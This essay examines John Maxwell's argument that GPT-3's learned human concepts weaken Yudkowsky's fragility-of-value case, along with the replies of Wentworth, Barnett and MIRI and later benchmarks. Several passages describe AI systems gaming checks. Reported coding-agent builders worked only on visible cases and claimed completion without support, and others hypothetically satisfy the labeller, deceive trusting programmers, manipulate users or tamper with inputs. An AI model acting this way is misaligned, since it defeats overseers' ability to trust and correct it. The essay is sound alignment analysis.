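# John Maxwell's argument that machine learning's grasp of human concepts weakens the fragility-of-value case for AI risk

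## The fragility-of-value argument and Maxwell's claim that GPT-3 undercut it

Many of the people who first warned that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe argued that human values have too many parts for anyone to write them all down. A powerful machine would therefore pursue a slightly different goal, they said, and that small difference would be enough to ruin everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this argument between 2007 and 2009 in a long series of essays, the Sequences. No machine could hold a conversation at that time. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that had learned from a huge quantity of text and could continue almost any passage, including passages about right and wrong.

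John Maxwell writes on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate takes place, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site, where his posts include *The Goodhart Game* (2019). In 2020 he argued on LessWrong that GPT-3 had done a lot to invalidate the fragility-of-value argument, and that the people who relied on it had switched to a different argument without noticing.

### The older argument

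Complexity of value is the claim that what humans value has no short description. In *Complexity of value*, a reference page he last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky specifies that he is talking about an AI that must do right things "without further looking at humans" and without extensive human advice to learn from later. Such an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences from the start. He illustrates this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These items do not reduce to one another. A machine that cared only about happiness might give people a little freedom while it was weak, because that would make them a little happier. Once powerful, it would increase happiness more effectively by producing a large number of brains at maximum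 happiness.

Yudkowsky also argues that a clever machine will not adopt the list on its own. He relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant mind could devote itself to making paperclips. He also contrasts morality with factual knowledge. Finding out what is true has a simple core (prefer simple hypotheses, update on the evidence), which is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later work out how the planets move. He thinks morality has no such core, so an AI that behaves well on every moral problem in its training may still behave badly on a new one.

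Fragility of value is the claim that a future optimised for almost-right values, with one component missing or wrong, could be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky illustrates this with invented numbers. If a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness is cut to 950 bytes, the resulting AI may produce 0% of the value, not 95%, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody conscious to be there. The best-known example comes from his essay "Value is Fragile" (January 2009) and is reprinted in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter of an online book on AI risk. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom, so it finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, has objected that this is a rather special way of being slightly wrong. Deleting boredom is a big change to one part, and the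 example gives no reason to think that a small error spread over the whole specification would do the same damage.

Yudkowsky had already made the argument as a story in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (November 2007), about an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes chosen outcomes more probable. In the retelling in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you ask the pump to get her out. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. You rewind time and forbid explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A dozen attempts later, you ask for her to be sitting unharmed in the chair beside you. She is, but twelve firemen are dead or crippled. The moral is that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human value system.

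Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point with an older story. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and starved when his food did. Russell's name for a machine that achieves the objective people gave it, when that objective is not what they wanted, is the King Midas problem. In more technical language the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing people want, and Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once somebody optimises it. (Maxwell did not use Russell's phrase in the 2020 exchange. His target was Yudkowsky's version.)

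The obvious solution is to let the machine learn values from examples, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2008 in *Magical Categories*. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2001 that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard wrote indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its powers of recognition would exceed a human's, and tiny pictures of smiles would certainly not fool it. Maxwell took a similar position twelve years later.

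Yudkowsky answered by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. If a concept is a rule that sorts every image into "yes" or "no", there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts. After n different examples, 2^(2^65,536 − n) remain, and exactly half of those sort any given unseen image into "yes". Only a full set of 2^65,536 labels would single out one concept. How the learner classifies new images therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise one way and not another, which may not match what the person doing the labelling had in mind.

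He illustrates the mismatch with a story he admits may be a legend. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without, then tested it on 100 new photographs, and it sorted every one correctly. But the Pentagon found it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest in sunshine, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

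The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because it applies equally to cats and handwriting, which machines learn to recognise from examples anyway. The inductive bias of neural networks happens to suit them. Yudkowsky's better argument, in the same essay, is that the borders of some concepts depend on everything else a person values. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however many, could not teach an AI whether ending that support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece had to consider such a case when deciding who was dead.

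### What Maxwell argued in 2020

Maxwell's reply uses several machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system learns to predict a label y from an input x by training on example pairs, such as a photograph and the label "cat". In unsupervised learning, it learns the structure of data without labels, as GPT-3 did by predicting the next piece of text. Both methods give the model a learned representation, the internal features it uses to encode its inputs. Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to learn another from few examples.

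The fullest statement is a comment under a post by the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth had noted that people get GPT-3 to do a task by showing it a few examples, and he had called this an alignment problem, alignment being the work of getting an AI system to do what people want. Set out as premises and a conclusion, Maxwell's answer was:

1. The complexity of human value was a key argument for AI risk in the Sequences, and probably the key argument.
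2. GPT-3 picks up human concepts, including concepts of value, in the course of learning to predict human text.
3. What remains is to show the system by example which concept people want. This is supervised learning, an ordinary machine learning task with a large literature behind it.
4. So the case for risk has shifted from the complexity of value to the difficulty of programming by example, and its proponents have not acknowledged the shift.

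Maxwell did little in the comment to defend his claim about GPT-3's concepts, though he said further down the thread that a model that has read moral philosophy should have some notion of what "human values" means. In a later comment, he argued that if a dataset contains pictures with English captions, a system that has to predict the captions will do better by representing the pictures in terms of English-language concepts. On his account, the concepts come from the human-made data. He did not think that every intelligent system would arrive at human concepts, and he judged the strong form of that idea "pretty much false", pointing out that cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently.

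Maxwell apologised for sounding grumpy and explained, "It's not because I think superhuman AI is automatically gonna be safe." He was complaining that people were letting themselves be distracted by a version of the alignment problem that OpenAI could probably solve with a few months' work on GPT-3's interface. Elsewhere he wrote that he often found Yudkowsky's arguments shallow but was not calling the conclusion false. He was much more persuaded by arguments about mesa-optimisers, models that come out of training with an objective of their own, because he could see how the failure would happen.

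He had probably been thinking along these lines for at least a year. In the 2019 discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart*, a commenter who was very likely Maxwell wrote that he had yet to see a problem in Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's older term for aligned AI) that could not somehow be reduced to calibrated learning, in which a system's confidence matches how sure it ought to be. The same commenter wanted an AI to keep many models of human preferences and to stop and ask if a plan was unacceptable under even one of them. Maxwell has proposed a very similar scheme under his own name. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a related point in an interview that the Future of Humanity Institute presented as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He argued that human preferences may be hard to state precisely, but machine learning often produces behaviour that nobody could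 state precisely either.

### Did the argument shift?

Part of Maxwell's history is wrong. He summarised the old argument as a warning against expecting any intelligent system to discover our morality in the fabric of the universe, when it could just as easily maximise paperclips. That is the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky keeps separate from complexity of value. GPT-3 is no evidence against the thesis, because it learned about morality from things people wrote. Nor does GPT-3 refute complexity of value as Yudkowsky defined it. His definition covers an AI that gets no further look at humans, whereas GPT-3 was trained almost entirely on human writing, and its 175 billion parameters are not a short description. GPT-3 does threaten the step from "values are complex" to "building a safe AI is extremely difficult", which is the step Maxwell named as his target.

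Yudkowsky maintains that the step never depended on machines failing to understand people. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" denying that he or MIRI had ever thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the essay is about the complexity of what people need to get the AI to want. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied similarly, citing the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Rob Bensinger, a third MIRI writer, had made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

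The older texts support them on this. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that a superintelligence would keep acting on its programmers' imperfect understanding of human value long after it was smart enough to understand that value fully. In 2016 Yudkowsky warned that an AI that kept giving correct moral answers was more likely to have learned to say whatever made its programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of morality. Both passages predate GPT-3, so neither was written to defend the theory against it.

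Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong writer, accepted all this but again argued for Maxwell's side. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) separated two things that MIRI's writers had called hard. One was getting an AI to care about human values. The other was "value identification", producing an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as a person would. A model that merely understands values would not count, because it might lie or stay silent. But Barnett argued that GPT-4 comes close to such a function, because it answers moral questions sensibly when asked and mostly does what its users mean.

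His quotations show that MIRI treated this as a difficulty in its own right. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI and blamed the flood on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. He then said the critical work lay in two areas, designing a good value-learning process and connecting the machine's optimisation to the result.

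*Magical Categories* contains even better evidence for Maxwell. Yudkowsky wrote there that the novice thinks the task is to coerce an AI into doing what you want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", of conveying the borders of categories like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. Anyone who took that sentence at face value in 2008 had reason to change their mind when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Yet a few lines later Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has succeeded, and that the AI's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's on every human face. In this scenario, the AI behaves well while it is weak but wires people's faces into permanent smiles once it is strong enough.

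The biggest change was probably in the expected order of events. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that mastery to specify a goal. Bensinger has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language ability like GPT-3's arriving so early, and that it changed some of their models of AI. In 2010, when a commenter joked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky answered "Well said." On that view, any machine that could understand a wish would already be too dangerous to question safely. GPT-3 understood many English sentences but had no such power. Maxwell was therefore right that a real difficulty had shrunk, though he was wrong to suggest that the remaining one was new.

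People also disagree about how good the function has to be. Maxwell recalled, without giving a source, that people around MIRI used to think it would be good news if a faithful computer copy of a benevolent person arrived before advanced AI, which would put the bar at roughly human judgement. Barnett drew the same standard from "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", where Yudkowsky writes of the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain can make. Soares disagreed, telling Barnett that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough, because the hard part is singling out concepts that stay worth pursuing under very strong optimisation. But he also said that he did not think value learning was all that hard if an AI could take its goal indirectly, from what people would want on reflection, and he put choosing the goal at less than a fifth of the whole problem. Many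 readers evidently mistook the fragility of value for the whole argument, but Soares explained that he had generally led with it because it was the natural first step for most audiences.

Replying to Barnett in 2024, Yudkowsky went further. He wrote that even a perfect black box for rating outcomes would not make such approaches work, because nobody knows how to get an AI to point at anything. If the box is a person pressing a button, the AI may learn that drugging the person works just as well. Barnett answered that checking a machine's work is easier than doing it, so supervisors could stay in control. Another participant pointed out that, on the more pessimistic view, the complexity of human values would hardly matter. If an AI's goal comes out of training more or less by luck, a particular goal that takes N bits to write down turns up with a probability of about 2^−N. Even a crude goal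 takes many bits, so simple human values would be nearly as hopeless a target as complex ones. The argument would then rest on what alignment researchers call the pointing problem, the difficulty of making a system act on one particular concept in its model of the world. Wentworth had told Maxwell in 2020 that this was the hard part.

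## The working systems Maxwell pointed to

Maxwell replied to Wentworth that engineers single out concepts inside trained models all the time, and asked how transfer learning could work if this were so hard. In the method he relied on, a model first undergoes unsupervised learning on plenty of data, then supervised learning on a few labelled examples. A few are enough because the model can reuse the features it has already developed. Researchers call combining unlabelled and labelled data semi-supervised learning, and Maxwell noted that a Google Scholar search for the term gave him almost 100,000 results.

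He saw two obvious ways for this to go wrong. The model might learn a bad feature, such as a subtly wrong meaning of "love". Or it might learn good features, but the examples might pick out the wrong one. If someone labels actions as good or bad to teach altruism, the labels might fit "maximise the number of grandchildren" equally well. For the second problem, Maxwell proposed active learning, in which the system looks for cases where its candidate rules disagree and asks a person about them. He worried more about failures nobody had thought of. For instance, a very advanced system might offer its user a tempting chance to become dictator of the world, just to test whether the user's altruism was sincere.

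### Word vectors and moral judgements

Maxwell's simplest example used word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words with similar uses get similar lists. If he trained a classifier to sort these vectors into things people like and things people dislike, and it did badly, Maxwell could easily imagine people on LessWrong calling this a failure to solve the alignment problem. But if the classifier improved a lot when he switched to longer vectors, the problem was in the vectors. Wentworth agreed. By his definition, a failure that better general prediction would fix is not an alignment failure.

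Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ran something close to this experiment in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. In the everyday part, a model predicts whether the narrator of a first-person account clearly did something wrong. In the well-being part, it predicts which of two situations is more pleasant, which is nearly Maxwell's question about likes and dislikes. The simplest model averaged the word vectors in each text. The better ones were language models already trained on large amounts of text, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the ETHICS labels.

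The word-vector model averaged 33.5% on the standard test, where guessing gets 24.2%, and the best fine-tuned model averaged 71.0%. The amount of text does not explain the gap. The word vectors came from 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT learned from 3 billion, and its smaller version still averaged 51.6% after fine-tuning. Better representations led to far fewer errors with the same labels, roughly as Maxwell's example suggests, though the comparison isn't clean because averaging the word vectors discards word order. GPT-3, which saw a few examples in its prompt and had no further training, averaged only 39.3%, though it got 73.3% on everyday judgements, where guessing gets 50%. So GPT-3's grasp of morality was rather patchy when Maxwell appealed to it, at least as far as a few examples could bring it out.

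Some errors were bizarre. One fine-tuned model rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The models were also bad at telling controversial cases from clear ones. The best scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%. This makes Maxwell's remedy harder to carry out, because a system has to recognize doubtful cases before it can ask people about them.

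A better score would still not address Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo, because his argument was about cases that nobody has settled yet. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded scenarios on which people disagreed, and in the everyday part they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples on the same five areas, also excludes examples on which its annotators disagreed. These datasets test whether a model knows the settled moral opinions of a particular population.

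### Examples in place of prompts

In 2020 people steered GPT-3 by writing a prompt, an opening passage that the model continued. Maxwell considered this a detail of the product, since OpenAI could instead let users supply a list of input-output pairs and have the model predict the output for a new input. If the company also collected feedback on whether those predictions were right, he expected it to get better results than anyone could by adjusting prompts.

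Wentworth had argued that a system which imitates human writing will be hard to push beyond what humans know. In response, Maxwell suggested several prompts, not all of them serious. One could start with a university letterhead and the words "Top MIT scientists have made an important discovery", or with the beginning of an article in *Nature*. One could also write that Google had released a super-advanced AI aligned with human values and that, given X, it says Y. "Boom! I solved the alignment problem!" he added. Wentworth's original post explains that a prompt works if human writing that began that way would probably contain what you want. Human writing that quotes a perfectly aligned AI is fiction or advertising, so GPT-3 would most likely continue with something a novelist or a press officer might have made up.

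Maxwell's more serious proposal did much better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these by supervised learning. The contractors also ranked the model's own answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, using the reward model's score as the reward.

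Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so Maxwell was right that feedback would beat prompting. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in the fine-tuning data. It had apparently learned something as general as "do what the instruction says" from the fine-tuning examples. Unfortunately, it usually followed harmful instructions too.

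### From a description to a program

Maxwell's most ambitious example came from GitHub, a site where programmers share their code. Projects there usually have a README, a file that explains in ordinary language what the software does. Maxwell wrote that if a system could learn to predict the code from the README, it could automate most software development. He admitted that the usual methods of 2020 were not remotely capable of this. But he thought a collection of READMEs paired with their code came "pretty close to pinpointing" the notion of "do what I mean". As he understood the classic arguments for AI risk, they assume that this notion is unavailable.

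Wentworth thought this was a bad interface. He compared it to handing a programmer a random README and asking for the whole program, with no feedback. That is a step in the waterfall model of software development, where a team writes a specification and then implements it in one go, and he said developers generally think the model works very badly. Maxwell replied that waterfall works badly because programmers are slow and expensive and their customers don't always know what they want. If a machine can produce the finished program for free, the customer can try it, change the README and run the machine again.

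Researchers have since tested almost exactly this. *RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether coding systems could build a complete web service from a README. The best system scored 23.67% for correctness on Python projects. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gave coding agents a detailed product description, a list of the required interfaces and an empty folder. GPT-6 Astra built 15 of 17 projects well enough to pass every hidden test and narrowly missed on the other two, passing 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. The whole set cost about $81 and took a little over four hours, or roughly $5 and 15 minutes per project. Eleven of the projects are well known and were probably in the training data, so the success rate on new software may be lower. Even so, Maxwell's assumption that a finished program would cost next to nothing now looks reasonable.

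But those descriptions were thorough, covering boundary and failure cases, and customers rarely write like that. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut specifications averaging 6,764 tokens down to vague requests of 276, then let agents ask a simulated customer up to 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude (74% against 70%) but passed slightly fewer tests, so finding out what the customer wanted was only part of the difficulty. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones would presumably do better.

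One result from *ICAE-Bench* helps Maxwell's case against Wentworth, who had called programming by example a bad interface. On 50 smaller projects, the model GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of tests when the researchers put files of example inputs and outputs in its workspace, but only 37.4% when it had to get the same examples by asking. The tests include those examples, which may account for some of the gain.

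Maxwell's cycle of trying and revising also needs somebody to notice when the program is wrong, and coding agents can't yet be relied on to do that. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote checks for 291 pieces of software from written specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of them. The agents tended to copy the behaviour of a sample program they had seen, so their checks rejected other programs that the specification allowed. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write complete test suites for 165 applications from descriptions alone, and concluded that "agents can build software they cannot verify". Maxwell had in mind a human customer, who can judge many programs just by using them. That customer is much like the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, who rewinds time after each disaster and words the wish more carefully. This works well for software, because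 a bad draft does no harm if nobody relies on it, but it is much less reassuring for a system that acts in the world, where nobody can rewind time.

### The phrase "human values"

The commenter dxu objected to Maxwell's more basic remark that reading moral philosophy should give a model some notion of "human values". dxu replied that GPT-3 learns to imitate human discourse, and that even if it encodes what people value somewhere inside, nothing ties that encoding to the phrase "human values". According to dxu, moral philosophers are confused and use the phrase too inconsistently for anyone to infer one fixed concept from it.

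Maxwell asked whether dxu's problem was the same as the one with "tasty ice cream flavors", his earlier example of an unnatural category, since everyone has their own favourites. Wentworth had said the category was natural enough once you know who is speaking, so Maxwell suggested naming the speaker. People could ask what a particular moral philosopher would endorse or, even better, what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse. Wentworth answered that dxu's problem was different. The committee's opinion is a proxy for human values, and a system that learns to predict that opinion has learned the proxy.

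Maxwell replied that, in that case, the moral judgements of an upload, a computer copy of a benevolent person, are also a proxy, and an inferior one. He accused Wentworth of rejecting a good option because it wasn't perfect. Wentworth was willing to reject the upload too. He would not let any human launch nuclear weapons without a second key and many other safeguards, and he expected powerful AI to be far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Maxwell pointed out that some people can launch them today. He also objected, fairly, that "we have to be perfectionists" is a much weaker claim than "disaster is the default". But his comparison with an upload leaves out the part Wentworth thought was hard. An upload of a kind person would presumably want good things and act on that, whereas some other system has to act on a prediction of what a committee would say.

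InstructGPT greatly weakens dxu's objection. OpenAI did not need GPT-3 to have the right meaning for the phrase "human values", because the contractors' examples specified the target, as in Maxwell's recipe. Wentworth's objection holds up better. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not to any broader notion of human values. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The model also learned what the contractors rewarded, which was not quite the same as being helpful. It sometimes hedges when a simple question has one fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspect this is because the contractors were told to reward humility.

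### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

A good score on a test like ETHICS means that a model can tell what people approve of and will report it when asked, but not that it will act accordingly. A con artist who understood his victims perfectly would score as well as an honest person. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have known this, since they describe their dataset as a way "to measure, but not load, ethical knowledge".

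A critic in the same thread told Maxwell that he was talking about prediction, whereas the fragility of value concerns what an agent does. Maxwell replied that a solution to the prediction task could probably be used as the reward for a system that acts. InstructGPT's reward model is used this way. Maxwell also replied to a dilemma in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: an AI that is too simple may be unable to represent human values, while one that is clever enough may resist any attempt to change its goals. He expected future versions of GPT to understand human values without resisting. The critic said this was only because such systems have no motivations to defend. Maxwell's expectation was reasonable for InstructGPT, at least, since GPT-3 understood enough to be worth correcting and OpenAI corrected it cheaply. But higher approval ratings from contractors don't show whether a model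 is pursuing what they want or their approval, because both goals mostly lead to the same answers on ordinary requests.

Coding agents may not offer a better test, even though they work towards a result for a long time. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked them to build other agents for a customer, and none came close to delivering what the customer had asked for. Some of the products worked only on the cases the builder could see, and some builders said they had finished with nothing to support the claim. An agent might do this because it misunderstood the request, or because it understood the request perfectly well but had learned in training to satisfy whatever gets checked.

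## The theoretical objection that containing a concept is not using it

Wentworth had a theoretical reason to expect a system to learn to satisfy whatever gets checked, however well it understands the request. He agreed with Maxwell that a model trained only to predict would easily acquire some notion of human values. But he denied that labelled examples could reliably make a system act on that notion, because supervised learning only rewards better prediction. He argued this in parts in the 2020 thread and more fully in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), a post he wrote partly because of the exchange.

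### The argument from physics

A computer that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they would do, including what they would say about right and wrong, so in one sense it would have learned their values. But nothing in a list of molecular positions is marked "what Alice wants". To make a machine act on Alice's values, someone would still have to find the enormously complicated function of those positions that identifies her values. Wentworth calls this function the embedding of her values in the model, and finding it is the pointing problem in its purest form.

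Wentworth then argued that better prediction favours lower-level models. A concept like "koala" leaves out information, such as the position of each hair, and a model that keeps all the information can always predict at least as well. The best possible predictor would start from the laws of physics and update its beliefs about particles as observations came in, which he calls "Bayesian updates on low-level physics". It would not need concepts like "koala" or "person". Real systems use such concepts because they lack the computing power for the full calculation. Wentworth concluded that if engineers select systems only for prediction and keep adding computing power, the systems will eventually stop using the human concept.

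Maxwell first took this for the bias-variance trade-off in machine learning. A model that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), while one that is too flexible also fits the accidents of its training data (variance). Engineers usually deal with this by cross-validation, holding back some of the data and seeing which model predicts it best. Maxwell asked why that wouldn't work here. Wentworth answered that he meant a trade-off between computing power and accuracy. His physics model is the ideal model and doesn't overfit. The only reason people don't use it is that it takes too much computing power to run. Cross-validation would not help, because the physics model would also predict the held-back data best.

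### Koalas and the person who labels them

Maxwell thought the objection made a routine problem look mysterious. Suppose someone trains a network to tell many animals apart, none of them marsupials. The network's features could still be combined to describe a koala, and further training on labelled marsupials teaches it to recognise koalas. He called this "a boring application of transfer learning". He said GPT's case was easier because its training text already covered human values. Finding those values in GPT might be harder than characterising a koala, but he thought the difference was one of degree.

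Wentworth generally agreed with that, and said his objection applied to koalas too. Training rewards the network for predicting the label, and the label comes from a physical process in which a person looks at a picture and decides what to call it. A model of that process can predict the labels better than a model of koalas can.

Suppose somebody labels 1,000 photographs "koala" or "not koala" and mistakenly labels 20 wombats, all photographed from behind, as koalas. A perfect koala detector matches 980 of the labels, but a model of the labeller that includes the confusion about wombats matches all 1,000, so training favours the model of the labeller. More labels from the same person make this worse, because 10,000 labels would contain about 200 mistakes that count against the koala detector.

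The koala detector is more likely to be learned if the mistakes are random, because nothing in the photographs would then predict them, and a learner given only photographs could do no better on new ones than to recognise koalas. It is also more likely to be learned if training favours simple models, because a model of the labeller must include a theory of the mistakes as well as a koala detector. Specifying which 20 photographs out of 1,000 are wrong takes about 138 bits, so a learner that minimises total description length would include a theory of the mistakes only if it were shorter than that. With 100,000 labels and 2,000 mistakes, the limit rises to about 14,000 bits.

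Wentworth considered a similar possibility in *Alignment By Default*. He hoped for data good enough that human values would help the system predict the labels, but too poor for it to work out how people had collected them. He warned that there might be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

Maxwell thought engineers could create it. For example, they could train a system only on data from before 2000, which would teach it plenty about human values and very little about how somebody gathered labels in 2020. They could also include a few deliberately wrong labels and check whether the trained system recognised them as wrong. Wentworth liked the idea of including wrong labels but didn't think the cut-off date would help much, because by the collection process he meant everything that shapes the data apart from people's values. If the data are philosophers' writings, this includes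 their skill as writers and desire to impress. If the data are people's choices, it includes their habits and mistakes. Data from before 2000 would also be full of these.

### Keeping several models

Maxwell also replied that a system could keep a diverse set of models that all fit the data, instead of only its best predictor. It could then ask a person about cases where the models disagreed, as in active learning, or take only actions that all the models rated acceptable. He thought human brains also keep multiple models, since someone who defines "sandwich" and then abandons the definition on seeing an odd example must have more than one way of recognising a sandwich. Wentworth thought this showed only that the definition was a poor description of the person's concept.

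More importantly, Wentworth said that Maxwell was solving the wrong problem. Extra models help when the data fit more than one target, but in his view the data determine the target completely, and "we're asking for a proxy rather than the thing we actually want".

Whether he was right depends on how closely the models have to fit. If the system in the invented case keeps only models that match all 1,000 labels, it discards the koala detector. The remaining models all reproduce the labeller's mistake about wombats, so they agree with one another and the system never refers the wombats to a person. But if it keeps every model that matches at least 97% of the labels, the koala detector survives and disagrees with the others about the wombats, so the system refers them to a person. The original labeller will probably repeat the mistake, but a zoologist will not. If the system instead abstains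 wherever its models disagree, it doesn't need the zoologist, and it leaves out only about 2% of the photographs.

So Maxwell's method can work even when the labels favour a proxy, if the right concept is among the models and the system either holds back or asks someone more reliable. Wentworth accepted something close to this in another exchange with him. He wrote that if an AI's range of possible meanings included the right one, checking that an action was acceptable under all of them would probably be enough to avoid disaster, though such an AI would miss opportunities.

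Asking people is harder when the subject is values. In *The Pointers Problem* (November 2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already treats genocide as important, the pictures may show no sign of it, and he will rank that world as highly as a world without one. If he sees mass graves in a few pictures of news broadcasts and ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news. More questions of the same kind won't fix this, because his answers depend on what he sees in the pictures and he cares about what is really happening.

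Wentworth then states the pointing problem in general terms. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables, meaning parts of a person's model of the world that the person infers from the senses and doesn't observe directly. People want the stranger to be happy even if they never find out. An AI meant to help them must therefore work out what, in the real world or in its own model, corresponds to each of these things. Sometimes nothing does, as when somebody cares about the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth makes an exception for AI that purely imitates people, which he thinks has a mostly different set of problems. The objection therefore applies less to GPT-3 as a text predictor, but the exception doesn't cover Maxwell's plan to use GPT-3's concepts to specify a goal.

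A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* argued that asking the user when hypotheses disagree is a reasonable defence in some designs, but that an AI that learns values might manipulate the user or tamper with its own inputs. In that case, even correct predictions about everything observable might not reveal the right values.

Maxwell gave his best answer later, while discussing a puzzle from the Alignment Research Center. In the puzzle, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people train it to report whether the diamond is still there. It might instead learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe, which is the koala labeller's problem again. Maxwell suggested training many translations from the AI's concepts into human ones, and investigating whenever even one of them implied that the diamond was gone.

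He also pointed out that engineers control the training data, so they can construct examples in which the proxy gives the wrong answer. In one of his examples, a robotic arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps. The engineers replace it with an identical new one, record someone walking past, and splice the recordings together. A model that predicts what the damaged microphone would have recorded now does worse than one that predicts what a working microphone would have recorded. This directly answers Wentworth, because the data no longer favour the proxy. But somebody has to know the right answer in every such example, and Maxwell worried that a system might learn to take the doctoring into account.

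### Limited computing power

Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to simulate a person molecule by molecule any time soon. He also accepts that real networks use human concepts. In some of them, a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees, although nobody told the network what a tree was.

Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone on the next hill, because noise in between hides their effects. But someone who knows that it is a tree can infer a lot, including things about other trees. Systems with limited computing power benefit from using such summaries, so different systems should tend to arrive at the same ones. Wentworth expected this to continue "for the foreseeable future". He put the chance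 at about 70% that neural networks and similar systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

That is most of what Maxwell needed for his claim that GPT picks up human concepts, but Wentworth was much more pessimistic about getting a system to use them. Given a simple embedding, he put the chance that further training on human data or feedback would produce an aligned system at 10–20%. This puts the chance of the whole path working at roughly 10% in the short term, and he guessed half that in the long term. He most expected failure because people would try things, keep the systems that seemed to work, and so select for systems that look good.

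The physics argument supports two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that a good enough predictor will eventually stop using a human concept. This depends on computing power that may never exist, and Wentworth admitted that he had no idea when it would happen, beyond an extreme upper bound. The stronger claim, that training on labels rewards a model for predicting the labeller, doesn't depend on physics. Learning what a group of contractors tends to approve of takes little computing power, and InstructGPT probably learned some of this when it learned to hedge.

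Maxwell also asked why anyone would build a system that discards its abstract concepts once it no longer needs them. Wentworth replied that selecting only for prediction would produce one, and that anyone who selects for something else has to say what it is. Maxwell later gave a partial answer, describing learning as minimising the error in reconstructing the data plus a second term that makes the representation useful, such as a penalty for complexity or a requirement to remove noise. Engineers already use such terms. They can keep a representation compact, but a compact representation won't necessarily use the human concept of value.

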